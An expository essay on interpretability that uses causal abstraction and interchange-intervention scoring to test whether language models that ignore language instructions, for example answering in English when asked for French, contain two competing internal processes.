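# Approximate causal abstraction: how well a two-process model must fit before instruction override counts as a conflict

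## What it means to find two processes in one network

An instruction override occurs when a language model gives the answer its training made habitual even though the prompt explicitly asks for something else. The clearest cases involve the language of the reply, as when a user writes "Respond in French", then asks in English for a summary, and gets a good summary in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, collected 4,500 English prompts that each ask for a reply in another language, and passed a reply only if every line was in that language. When the prompt asked for French, Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, passed 53.1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 93.5%. Meta's next version, Llama 3.1, reached 90.5%. The failure has continued since those models were released. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in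 *TLPO*, call it persistent, and Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, give defaulting to English as their example of it.

Here, English is the trained response, the answer a model tends to give because of its training unless instructed otherwise. Psychologists call such a response prepotent and usually study it with the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Language models do badly on text versions of the task. In *CogBattery* (2026), their accuracy falls from 92.6% when word and colour agree to 55.5% when they clash, while human accuracy falls from 97.6% to 92.5%, though the gap is much smaller for models of 27 billion parameters or more. Marchisio and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On prompts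 written in six languages other than English, the untuned model stayed in the right language 94.7% of the time and the tuned one 12.1%. They attribute the English habit to tuning data that was mostly English.

People describe the French case in two ways. Some see a conflict between two processes in the network, one favouring English by default and the other favouring French because the prompt asked for it, with the first having the stronger effect. Others explain the result without separate processes. Choo and colleagues define a language model as a conditional probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the text so far, and on this view the distribution simply favoured an English token for this prompt.

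The choice affects how one would repair the model. Choo and colleagues find the first token in the wrong language, take the most probable candidates at that position, and train the model away from the ones that lead into the wrong language. Their method needs no theory of the model's inner parts. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) based their repair on such a theory. They put English instructions around multiple-choice questions in other languages and gave them to the open-weight model Qwen-3-32B. Compared with prompts wholly in the target language, accuracy rose from 51.77% to 60.5%, while the share of replies in the target language fell from 45.17% to 8.35%. Task skill and language control seemed to them to have distinct mechanisms, so they retrained only the last layers, 3–5% of the parameters, and the model then replied in the right language more than 98%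 of the time. Retraining the whole model worked about as well, though, so the success of the smaller repair is weak evidence about how many processes there are.

The choice also affects what to expect of correct replies. If a standing pull towards English exists, it is presumably also present when the model answers in French, and a harder prompt might make the model answer in English instead. GPT-4o's pass rate over all the languages fell from about 97% on simple prompts to 82.1% on complex ones, but a distribution that varies from prompt to prompt would fit those numbers just as well.

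Whether two processes conflict also depends on which two they are. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes "two interacting processes" behind unintended language switching, but one maintains the target language and the other represents meaning, so neither is a habit opposing an instruction. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examines Llama 3 8B on prompts written in the target language. It finds that English tokens dominate the early and middle layers whether or not the reply comes out in the right language. When it does, the target language overtakes English in the last few layers. When it doesn't, this shift has failed, which is different from one process overriding another.

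### The network as a causal model

Causal abstraction tests such descriptions against the inside of the network. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to replace its rule with a constant and recompute everything downstream. A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input, and its weights supply the rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we therefore already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and can measure and set any variable exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. But the facts in this form explain nothing to a human reader.

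The networks in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer adds something to that vector. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the vector at the end of the prompt into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into the next-token distribution:

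$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over all the candidates. Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example with five candidates to follow "the quick brown". The word "fox" has a logit of 0.75 and gets a probability of 36.5%, and the Chinese word for fox, with a logit of −0.20, gets 14.1%. If the model samples straight from this distribution, about one draw in seven switches language, and nothing in the arithmetic looks like a struggle.

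The analyst proposes a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables, as a description of what the network computes. A two-process model of the French case could have a variable $T$ for the pull of the trained response, a variable $I$ for the pull of the instruction, and an output that is English whenever $T$ is larger than $I$. A one-process model would have a single variable for the favoured language, with no separate pulls behind it. To connect either model to the network, the analyst needs an alignment, which maps each high-level variable to a part of the network and translates the numbers found there into the variable's values. That part is often a direction in a layer's vector, spread over many units. The high-level model ignores any part of the network that the alignment leaves out.

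### One swap, step by step

The basic test is the interchange intervention, or swap. The analyst runs the network on a base input but sets one internal part to the value it has on another input, the source.

Suppose the base input is the prompt that failed, "Respond in French" followed by a long English request about clinical trials. In the two-process model, let $T = 3$ and $I = 2$ for this prompt, so the output is English. The source input is a short prompt, "Respond in French. What is concrete made of?", which the network answers in French. For this prompt, let $T = 3$ and $I = 4$.

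Swapping $I$ in the high-level model leaves $T$ at 3, changes $I$ to 4, and changes the output to French. To make the same swap in the network, the analyst runs the source prompt and saves the activations that the alignment assigns to $I$, such as one direction in the layer-14 vector at the last token. The analyst then runs the base prompt up to layer 14, overwrites that direction with the saved value, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the reply begins in French, the network matches the high-level model on this swap. If it begins in English, either the model is wrong or the alignment assigns the wrong activations to $I$.

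One agreement proves little, because the one-process model also passes this test. Its single variable has the value "French" on the source prompt, and carrying that value over also gives a French reply.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports real swaps close to this one, using Llama 2 7B and pairs of translation prompts. The source prompt might be for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the base prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from source to base, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts. Copying at any of the first dozen layers had no effect, and the network still output the Chinese for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16 it output "limone", the right concept in the wrong language. At later layers it output "libro", so both the concept and the language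 had changed. An intervention in the middle range can therefore set the output language without changing the meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports changing the output language through a small set of features in the final layers, so an alignment for "output language" has more than one candidate site. Neither result shows a conflict. The translation prompts did not set a habit against an instruction, and the swaps changed the choice of language, which a one-process model also includes.

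### Exact causal abstraction

A high-level model is an exact abstraction of a network when agreement of this kind holds everywhere. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues put it in one equation:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

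$L$ is the low-level model, here the network, and $H$ is the high-level one. $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and "Solve" stands for the values all the variables settle on after the intervention. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the network into values of the high-level variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on $H$. In the French case, the left side means overwriting the activations, letting the network run, and using the alignment to translate the outcome into high-level values. The right side means setting $I$ to 4 and working out the rest by hand. The two sides must match on $T$ and $I$ as well as on the reply, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

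The equation alone allows some strange pairings. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) considers it arguably too flexible and uses a narrower relation instead. For networks, the usual extra condition is that the sets of activations assigned to different high-level variables don't overlap.

Exact abstraction is possible, at least for a network built for the purpose. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs. The network matches the algorithm on all 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input, and on all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

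Training does not guarantee this. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, and does not reward a network for keeping the influence of the instruction separate from the influence of habit. A single mismatch breaks the equation. The equation can fail even before any swap, if two prompts produce the same numbers in the part aligned with $I$ but the high-level model assigns them different values of $I$.

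Correct outputs also don't show that a network uses the hypothesised process. Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then the third. If the partial sum from a base input of 1, 3, 5 is replaced with the one from a source input of 4, 5, 6, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. A network can add every triple correctly and still return something else here, because it computes its sums in another way. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it was right on 88.5% of test items. Their swaps showed that it only partially implemented the logical model behind the task. They counted that as a success because a weaker network showed no such structure at all.

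Beckers and Halpern (2018) wrote in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the mappings between levels are "only approximately correct" in most real-life settings. Exact abstraction either holds or it doesn't, and it almost never holds for trained language models. A finding that such a network contains two processes therefore rests on a partial fit, which analysts express as a graded score, such as the share of swaps on which the network and the two-process model agree.

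### One distribution, several causes

Every language model draws its reply from one final softmax, including any model that has two well-separated pulls inside, so the single softmax is not evidence for the single-distribution description. Suppose only an English and a French token are in play, with logits of 1 and 0, which gives the English token a probability of 73%. A pull of 3 towards English and a pull of 2 towards French would produce that one-point gap, and so would a single component that scores English one point higher. The distribution is identical in both cases, so only an intervention inside the network could tell them apart. Geiger and colleagues criticise explanation methods that look only at inputs and outputs on the same grounds, because such methods give the same account of two networks that behave alike, however different their internals are.

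*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows that a word's old meaning can weaken a model's preference for the right answer without changing the answer it gives. The prompts give a familiar word a new meaning, such as defining "doctor" as "forest", and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest" and the habitual one is "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class", which has no habitual link to "hospital". With the control, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct favours "forest" over "hospital" by 16.78 on a logarithmic scale, which makes "forest" roughly 19 million times as probable. With "doctor", the margin is 8.03, or about 3,000 times. The old meaning therefore roughly halves the logarithmic margin, but an accuracy score would show no difference because the answer is right both times. The average effect was in the same direction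 in all 11 models Wang tested.

The margin between the right answer and its rival can shrink because the right answer lost support or because the rival gained it. In five small models, Wang redefined words as their opposites, then copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions, which restored nearly all of the margin. When the activation for the new meaning came from an unrelated item instead, less of the margin returned in every case tested. The logit of the habitual answer still fell, but the logit of the right answer fell much further. It would be impossible to tell from the margin alone which logit had moved. This still doesn't establish two processes, because the logits are outputs and a single mechanism could drive both.

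The best evidence offered for the single-distribution description also fits a two-process one. Marchisio and colleagues took 15 Chinese replies from Cohere's Command R model and found nine places where it slipped into English. The distribution was unusually flat at those places. Its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, averaged 1.228, against 0.356 elsewhere. The slips may therefore just be unlucky draws. But the sample is tiny, and these were stray switches in the middle of a reply, with no instruction for the model to override. Even a large sample would not settle the question, because two competing processes of nearly equal strength would be expected to produce a flat distribution, as would one process with no clear favourite.

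The output, then, cannot show whether the French request lost a contest, and trained networks fail the exact test that could. For partial fit, Geiger and colleagues call a high-level model an approximate abstraction once its score passes a cutoff, $\eta$, whose value they leave to the user. A two-process model that agrees with the network on 99 swaps out of 100 presumably captures something real, while one that agrees on 60 may reflect the analyst's choice of how to separate $T$ from $I$ more than it reflects the network. How partial can the fit be before "conflict" describes the analyst's model better than it describes the network?

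## Writing down the two-process model and its rivals

A good score counts in favour of a two-process model only if the model could have scored badly. The claim that English had the stronger pull cannot fail if the only evidence for it is that the reply was in English. A trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps, cannot fail either. To make a testable claim, the analyst has to specify in advance which values each pull can take, which prompts get which values, how the pulls combine, and which part of the network carries each pull.

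Suppose the pull of the trained response, now called $D$ for "default", is either 0 or 2, and the pull of the instruction, $I$, is either 1 or 3. As before, the trained response wins when $D$ exceeds $I$. In the French case, the analyst could assign $D = 2$ to requests in English and $D = 0$ to requests in French. The analyst could then assign $I = 1$ to prompts that ask for a French reply once, at the start, and $I = 3$ to prompts that repeat the demand just before the reply. This gives four types of prompt, written below as $(D, I)$. Only $(2, 1)$, an English request with a single instruction, produces an English reply. The numbers are invented, and only their order affects the choice of language.

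These values depend on the wording of the prompt, not on the reply. If English requests with a repeated instruction also get English replies, the model is wrong about those requests, and the analyst can't make it fit by deciding afterwards that $D$ must have been 4.

Once the analyst has named a site in the network for each pull, the rest of the alignment follows, as Geiger and colleagues explain. Whatever numbers appear at the $D$ site when the network reads a $(2, 3)$ prompt count as $D = 2$. Because the analyst assigns this label, it may not fit, and only the swaps test whether it does.

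### Three rivals for one site

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives a biological example of two models that agree on ordinary behaviour. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. In Jacob and Monod's model, a repressor protein blocks the genes for these enzymes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. Alternatively, lactose might switch the genes on directly. The two models' predictions differ when the gene for the repressor is defective. Under Jacob and Monod's model, the cell should make the enzymes all the time, which it does, whereas under the alternative it should still make them only when lactose is present.

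A two-process model needs to be compared with rivals. In one rival, the site that supposedly carries $D$ holds only the merged decision, meaning which answer the network favours, as in a one-process model. Swapping it would then carry over the source's answer. In another, the site is irrelevant, so a swap would leave the base's answer unchanged. In the crudest rival, the output is always the instructed answer. This is false of a network that gives the trained response on $(2, 1)$ prompts, but it is right about the other three prompt types, so a two-process model has to score higher than this rival for its score to be respectable.

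Four prompt types give 16 ordered pairs of source and base. The table shows what each model predicts when the analyst copies the $D$ site from source to base.

| Source $(D, I)$ | Base $(D, I)$ | Two-process | Merged decision | Irrelevant site | Always instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (0, 1) | trained | instructed | instructed | instructed |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | trained | trained | instructed | instructed |
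| (2, 3) | (2, 1) | trained | instructed | trained | instructed |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | trained | trained | trained | instructed |
| (2, 1) | (0, 3) | instructed | trained | instructed | instructed |
| (2, 1) | (2, 3) | instructed | trained | instructed | instructed |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | instructed | instructed | trained | instructed |
| (0, 3) | (2, 1) | instructed | instructed | trained | instructed |
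| the other eight pairs | | instructed | instructed | instructed | instructed |

Each rival differs from the two-process model on only four pairs, which will matter for scoring. Only the pair in the top row distinguishes the two-process model from all three rivals. Its source is an English request with a repeated instruction, and its base is a French request with a single instruction. Both get French replies, but the two-process model predicts that the swap will produce English, because it combines the source's $D$ of 2 with the base's $I$ of 1. The merged-decision and irrelevant-site models can only predict an answer that one of the two prompts already gets, so they predict French.

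Copying the instruction site $I$ from a $(0, 1)$ source into a $(2, 3)$ base should also produce English, even though each prompt gets French on its own. If a network passes at one site and fails at the other, the results support only half of the model.

An English reply after the top-row swap could also occur because overwriting activations damaged the network's record of the instruction. The network may produce English when that record is missing. The eight pairs on which all the models agree can serve as controls. If copying the site from a $(0, 3)$ source into a $(0, 1)$ base also produces English, damage is the likelier explanation, since $D$ is 0 in both prompts.

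Failure is also ambiguous. If every swap at the site gives the source's answer, the site may hold the merged decision, or it may hold both pulls, with the swap copying the source's $I$ along with its $D$. Using a smaller site, such as a single direction instead of a whole vector, might separate the two pulls.

### Why behaviour and logits cannot decide

Running the network without intervention is equivalent to a swap in which source and base are the same prompt. Geiger and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the high-level model, is then ordinary accuracy. On these four self-swaps, the two-process, merged-decision and irrelevant-site models all predict the same outputs. Behaviour therefore rules out the always-instructed model but does not distinguish between the other three.

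More elaborate behavioural experiments don't help much. Psychologists often vary two factors and check whether their effects add up, but Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that additive effects don't establish two separate parts. For example, the time people take to judge whether a number is larger or smaller than a target depends on how far apart the two numbers are and on whether the number appears as a numeral or a word, and these effects add up. A single module could produce the same times if its response depended on a weighted sum of the two factors. Similarly, if an English request and a weaker instruction each raised a language model's rate of English replies by a fixed amount, a single module could explain the result. Even a cross-over interaction, where one factor reverses the effect of the other, fits a single module if its response is nonlinear.

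Henson does identify a pattern that counts against a single module. It requires two different measurements of every condition. Both rise from the first condition to the second, then one rises and the other falls from the second to the third. No single internal quantity can produce this if each measurement either always rises or always falls as that quantity increases. One could look for this pattern in the logits of the English and French answers, but finding it would show only that more than one quantity affects the logits. The extra quantity may have nothing to do with instructions. For instance, adding the same amount to every logit changes both measurements but leaves the next-token distribution unchanged.

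Some parts of the network may raise the English logit while others raise the French one, and this can look like a contest in progress. But there are endless ways to write the margin between two logits as a difference. If the margin is $D - I$, then

$$D - I = (D + c) - (I + c)$$

for any function $c$ of the prompt. On a $(2, 1)$ prompt the margin is 1. With $c = 10$ it becomes a close struggle between 12 and 11, and with $c = -1$ it becomes 1 against 0, with no opposition at all. An analyst can take any margin, make up any values for $I$, and define $D$ as the margin plus $I$. Since this always works, the fact that it works is no evidence of a contest.

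The problem remains when we look at individual contributions. Even if they are real, adding up the positive and negative ones separately gives two totals for almost any network, so it doesn't show that one total follows the habit and the other follows the instruction.

Swaps can distinguish these splits because they combine values from two different prompts, so $c$ no longer has to cancel. If the site holds $D + c$ and the rest of the network supplies $I + c$, the margin after a swap is

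$$(D_s + c_s) - (I_b + c_b) = (D_s - I_b) + (c_s - c_b)$$

where $s$ marks values on the source and $b$ values on the base. Two of the rivals turn out to be special cases. With $c = -I$, the site holds $D - I$, the entire margin, which gives the predictions of the merged-decision model. With $c = -D$, the site always holds 0 and the margin is somewhere else, so the site is irrelevant. For the top-row pair, the original split gives a margin of $2 - 1 = 1$ after the swap, which means English. The other two give $2 - 3 = -1$ and $0 - 1 = -1$, which mean French.

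If $c$ is the same for every prompt, it cancels even in a swap. The two splits then differ only in their zero point, which is not a substantive difference. If $c$ varies a little, the swap may shift the margin without changing the answer, so it is worth recording the logits after each swap as well as the language of the reply.

### Both descriptions can be true

Suppose the top-row swap succeeds in layer 14, but by layer 25 every swap carries over the source's answer. Then the two-process model is right about layer 14 and the one-process model is right about layer 25, because the network has two pulls and merges them before the output. Dumas and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their translation swaps, where the language was separable from the concept in the middle layers but not later.

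A merged decision late in the network is not evidence against two processes, and neither is the single softmax. The two-process model differs from its rivals in whether any earlier stage keeps the two pulls separate.

A coarse description has to meet a standard that Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, calls conditional independence, which means that once the value of the coarse variable is fixed, further variation in the finer variables makes no difference to what one wants to explain. Temperature meets this standard for the pressure of a gas because, at a given temperature, how the individual molecules move makes no difference to the pressure, except in some extremely rare arrangements.

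"French is favoured" covers three of the four prompt types, $(0, 1)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(2, 3)$. All three get French replies, so the single variable is enough to explain the language of the reply. But their margins are −1, −3 and −1. If these are differences in logits, French is much more probable on $(0, 3)$ than on the other two, and the single variable leaves that out. Which description is adequate depends partly on whether the aim is to explain the language of the reply or its probability.

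A coarse model can also be right on every ordinary input but fail under intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. One unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't. Another holds the reverse, and a third holds the sum. The output is half the total of all three, so the inputs 3 and 5 give half of 0 + 2 + 8, which is 5. They simplify the two difference units into one yes-or-no variable for whether the first number is at least as large. The simplified model returns the right number for every pair of inputs. But copying the difference units' values from a run on 7 and 2 into the run on 3 and 5 makes the network output half of 5 + 0 + 8, or 6.5, while the simplified model gives 3. The outputs differ because the network's last step uses the size of the difference, which the yes-or-no variable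 doesn't record.

In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) compares two models of a binary cause $C$ and an effect $E$. In one, $E = 2C$. In the other, $C$ sets two intermediate variables, $A$ and $B$, to its own value, and $E = A + B$. Beckers argues that these are equivalent as far as $C$ and $E$ are concerned, since the number of paths between them is not essential causal information. By the same standard, a one-process and a two-process model that agree on every prompt would seem to be equivalent as far as prompts and replies are concerned. But the model with two paths also implies that setting $A$ to 1 while $C$ and $B$ stay at 0 would make $E$ equal 1, a value that no setting of $C$ can produce. The top-row swap also relies on setting one intermediate variable independently of the other.

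None of this shows which description is better when both hold. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionist accounts of explanation constrain the choice of variables too little to show that a high-level explanation is ever the best one. If that is right, swaps can establish that layer 14 keeps the pulls separate, but we would need a further argument for preferring to explain the reply in those terms.

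### Separate causes

Woodward's block sliding down a slope is a useful physical comparison. Gravity pulls it down the slope and friction resists, so its acceleration is

$$a = g\sin\phi - \mu g\cos\phi$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity, $\phi$ the angle of the slope and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction. This has the same form as $D - I$, and from the acceleration alone one could split it in any number of ways. Woodward's reason for counting two components is that each can change without the other. Greasing the slope lowers $\mu$ and leaves the rule for gravity as it was. Weaker gravity would reduce the friction too, because the block would press less hard on the slope, but it would not alter the rule that relates friction to that pressure. So the demand concerns the rules that govern the parts, and the values may still affect one another. If changing one supposed part always changes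 the rule for another, Woodward takes this as a sign that the division into parts is wrong.

Woodward's later paper gives a related test for variables, called independent fixability. Two variables are distinct if any value of one can be combined with any value of the other. Saying hello and saying hello loudly fail this test, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. $D$ and $I$ pass, since all four combinations are possible. "The favoured answer" fails if it means whichever answer has the larger pull, because nobody could set $D$ to 2, $I$ to 1 and the favoured answer to French. On that definition, it is not a third cause competing with the pulls. A later layer that stores the result is a distinct variable, since an analyst can overwrite it without changing $D$ or $I$.

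In a neural network, the requirement that two parts can be changed separately is almost too easy to meet, because an analyst can overwrite any two sets of activations separately as long as they don't overlap. The analyst also needs to show that the two sites behave like $D$ and $I$. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001) offers a criterion for mental processes: one experimental factor should influence part A but not part B, and another should influence B but not A. In the French case, translating the request from English into French should change the $D$ site but not the $I$ site, and repeating the instruction should do the opposite. A swap at the $D$ site should also leave the $I$ site unchanged. The analyst can check all this by reading the activations, before looking at any replies.

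Woodward doubts that psychology usually meets this demand. Psychologists draw diagrams with a box for each process but rarely have convincing evidence that the processes can be changed separately. Accounts of language models that borrow the idea of a prepotent response from psychology deserve the same doubt until someone has done the swaps.

The hypothesis also has to say what counts as a part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit with four binary inputs that checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and then compares the results. They contrast it with a circuit that computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, while an idle part records whether the first two match and has no effect on the output. A one-to-one translation of variables turns the one-step circuit into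 the original, because the result of the second check follows from the first check and the final answer. But "setting" the first check then means rewriting how parts of the circuit compute, instead of overwriting one value as in the original. Geiger et al. are willing to call this an implementation, though they don't think every implementation explains much. A network that stored the margin alongside an idle copy of $D$ could be translated in the same way, since $I$ is $D$ minus the margin. An analyst who restricts sites to directions in a layer, and interventions to overwriting them, rules out that kind of rewriting.

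### What "conflict" adds

Two separate causes conflict only if they favour outputs that can't both occur. The block has two opposed forces acting on it, but its motion is a compromise between them, and it would be odd to say that one had overridden the other. The choice of the next token meets the condition, because the token is either English or French. A whole reply may not, since a model can write half of it in each language.

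A conflict also requires something that selects between the outputs. In the two-process model, the comparison of $D$ with $I$ does this. A language model easily meets this condition, because choosing a token selects between every pair of candidates, including pairs that nobody would describe as being in conflict. A component that received both outputs and compared them would be more interesting, but the word "conflict" doesn't seem to require one.

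The harder condition is that both pulls are active on the same prompt. A network might instead contain a switch that turns on either an English process or a French one and leaves the other off. The two processes could then be completely separate without ever competing, and an English reply to a request for French would mean that the switch was in the wrong position.

The top-row swap is also relevant here because its $D$ comes from a prompt that got a French reply. If that value produces English when copied into another prompt, the pull towards English was present in the source prompt even though the instruction prevailed there. The pull might still have been present without reducing the margin in favour of French. To test this, the analyst can replace $D$ with 0 in the $(2, 3)$ prompt itself. The reply should stay French, but if the pull was active, the margin should grow from 1 to 3.

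## Scoring a model by swapping internal states

When an analyst runs many swaps on a trained language model, some come out as the two-process model predicts and others don't. Geiger and colleagues give a general recipe for turning such mixed results into one number, which they call approximate transformation. It starts from the equation for exact causal abstraction and measures how close the two sides are instead of requiring them to be equal:

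$$\text{score} = S_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

As before, $L$ is the network, $H$ is the high-level model, and $\tau$ translates from $L$ to $H$. The analyst has to choose the rest. $\mathrm{Sim}$ compares the two outcomes of a single intervention and returns a number. $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, so it determines how much each kind of swap counts. $S$ is a statistic, such as the mean, that combines these numbers into a score, which has to exceed the cutoff $\eta$.

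No single value of $\eta$ could suit every case, because the score depends so much on the other three choices. Even whether a good fit scores above or below the cutoff can change. Geiger and colleagues call $\mathrm{Sim}$ a "distance", but a distance shrinks as the fit improves, so an analyst who uses one needs a score below the cutoff.

Their own example uses a distance. One model adds whole numbers and the other adds only multiples of ten, so mapping a number from the first model to the second rounds it down to a multiple of ten. Rounding 17 and 25 down before adding gives 30, while adding first and then rounding down gives 40. The two results differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and otherwise they agree. The mean distance is therefore 4.5. If $\mathrm{Sim}$ recorded only whether the answers match, the models would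 score 55%. If $S$ were the maximum instead of the mean, the distance would be 10.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is what the recipe gives when $P$ covers only swaps, $S$ is the mean, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, since the mean of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\big]\Big]$$

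*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) defines IIA over every ordered pair of inputs. A language model has too many possible prompts to test every pair, so analysts test a sample, and how they choose it becomes part of $P$.

A perfect IIA score does not establish exact abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that testing by swaps is weaker than testing every setting of the activations, since a swap can only use values that some real input produces. IIA also compares only outputs. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built six small test cases, each with a sound and a faulty version, and IIA distinguished the two versions in only two cases. Their own measure also compares intermediate variables, and sometimes uses noise to overwrite the parts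 that the explanation leaves out. It detected all six faults with the noise, but only four without it. In one case, however, the noise sometimes pushed the sound version into states it would never normally reach, which raised that version's error.

### Average and worst case

Suppose 10% of the swaps involve conflict prompts, where habit and instruction favour different answers, and the rest involve prompts where they agree. A high-level model that is wrong on every conflict swap and right on all the others has an IIA of 90%, even though it fails completely as an account of conflict.

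Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C", and found a site with an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. The site seemed to track only C. This made no difference for most inputs, because the answer is C unless A and B are both true. The failures came mainly from swaps between those inputs and the ones where A and B are both true, which can't be inferred from the 0.78 alone.

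The filter analysts usually apply first is a bigger danger for work on instruction override. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables and circuits in networks, drops every example in which the network gives the wrong output for the base or the source, and Li and colleagues also keep only the inputs the network gets right. This makes sense for arithmetic, because it keeps the network's ordinary mistakes from counting against the explanation. But if "right" means obeying the instruction, the filter removes every override. An analyst testing a two-process model should instead keep the prompts on which the network gives the answer that model predicts (English for a $(2, 1)$ prompt) and report how many prompts this removes.

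In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the worst case instead of the average. They define a high-level model's error as the largest distance between the predicted and observed results over all allowed interventions and contexts, where a context is a setting of the outside factors (for a language model, the prompt). The model is an approximate abstraction at level $\alpha$ if this error is at most $\alpha$. They don't fix one distance measure because researchers care about different variables. If the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, one failed swap raises the error to 1, and the test is all or nothing again. Scoring the worst case is therefore more useful with a graded distance, such as the difference between the predicted and observed logit margins.

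Their versions for probabilistic models are less strict. The simplest gives each context a probability, averages the distance over contexts for each intervention, and takes the largest average. For researchers who can tolerate small errors, another version replaces the average with the probability of an error of at least $\beta$. They also consider high-level interventions that one could carry out in many ways. For example, one could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. So they average over the low-level interventions, weighted by how likely each one is, and take the maximum only over the high-level interventions.

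This last version suits the French example. Copying the $D$ site from either a $(2, 1)$ prompt or a $(2, 3)$ prompt sets $D$ to 2. If the site holds the merged decision, the network disagrees with the two-process model on 4 of the 16 pairs, an average error of 25%. All four disagreements are among the eight swaps that set $D$ to 2, so the largest error is 50%. If the site is irrelevant, two disagreements occur when $D$ is set to 2 and two when it is set to 0, so the average and largest errors are both 25%.

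The drawback of a maximum is that the analyst may never run the worst swap. Méloux and colleagues use the mean in their measure because it is easier to estimate from a sample.

### How far a score is above its floor

To illustrate IIA, Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that should output True only if both of its inputs, $p$ and $q$, are True. With 1 for True and 0 for False, its two hidden units are

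$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

and it outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are True and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four possible inputs. The high-level model has one variable per input, the first aligned with $h_1$ and the second with $h_2$. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of source and base, and with two units to swap there are 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so IIA is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%.

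Working through the weights shows that this score overstates how well the high-level model fits the network. The high-level model predicts True for only eight swaps, and all six failures are among them. For example, copying $h_1$ from (True, False) into (False, True) should give True, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network outputs False. The other two swaps copy (True, True) into itself, which changes nothing. A network that always output False would match the high-level model on the remaining 24 swaps and score 75%. For this network, always predicting False is right on 30 of the 32 swaps, compared with 26 for the high-level model.

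The score is too harsh in another respect. In each failed swap, the sum is either 0.95 or exactly 1, just short of what the network needs to output True. One training step on a single swap changed each weight by about 0.05 or less and raised IIA to 100%, without changing any of the ordinary answers.

A simple correction for the first problem is to measure how far the score has come from the floor to perfection. The floor is the score that the high-level model would get if the network worked as an empty rival describes:

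$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

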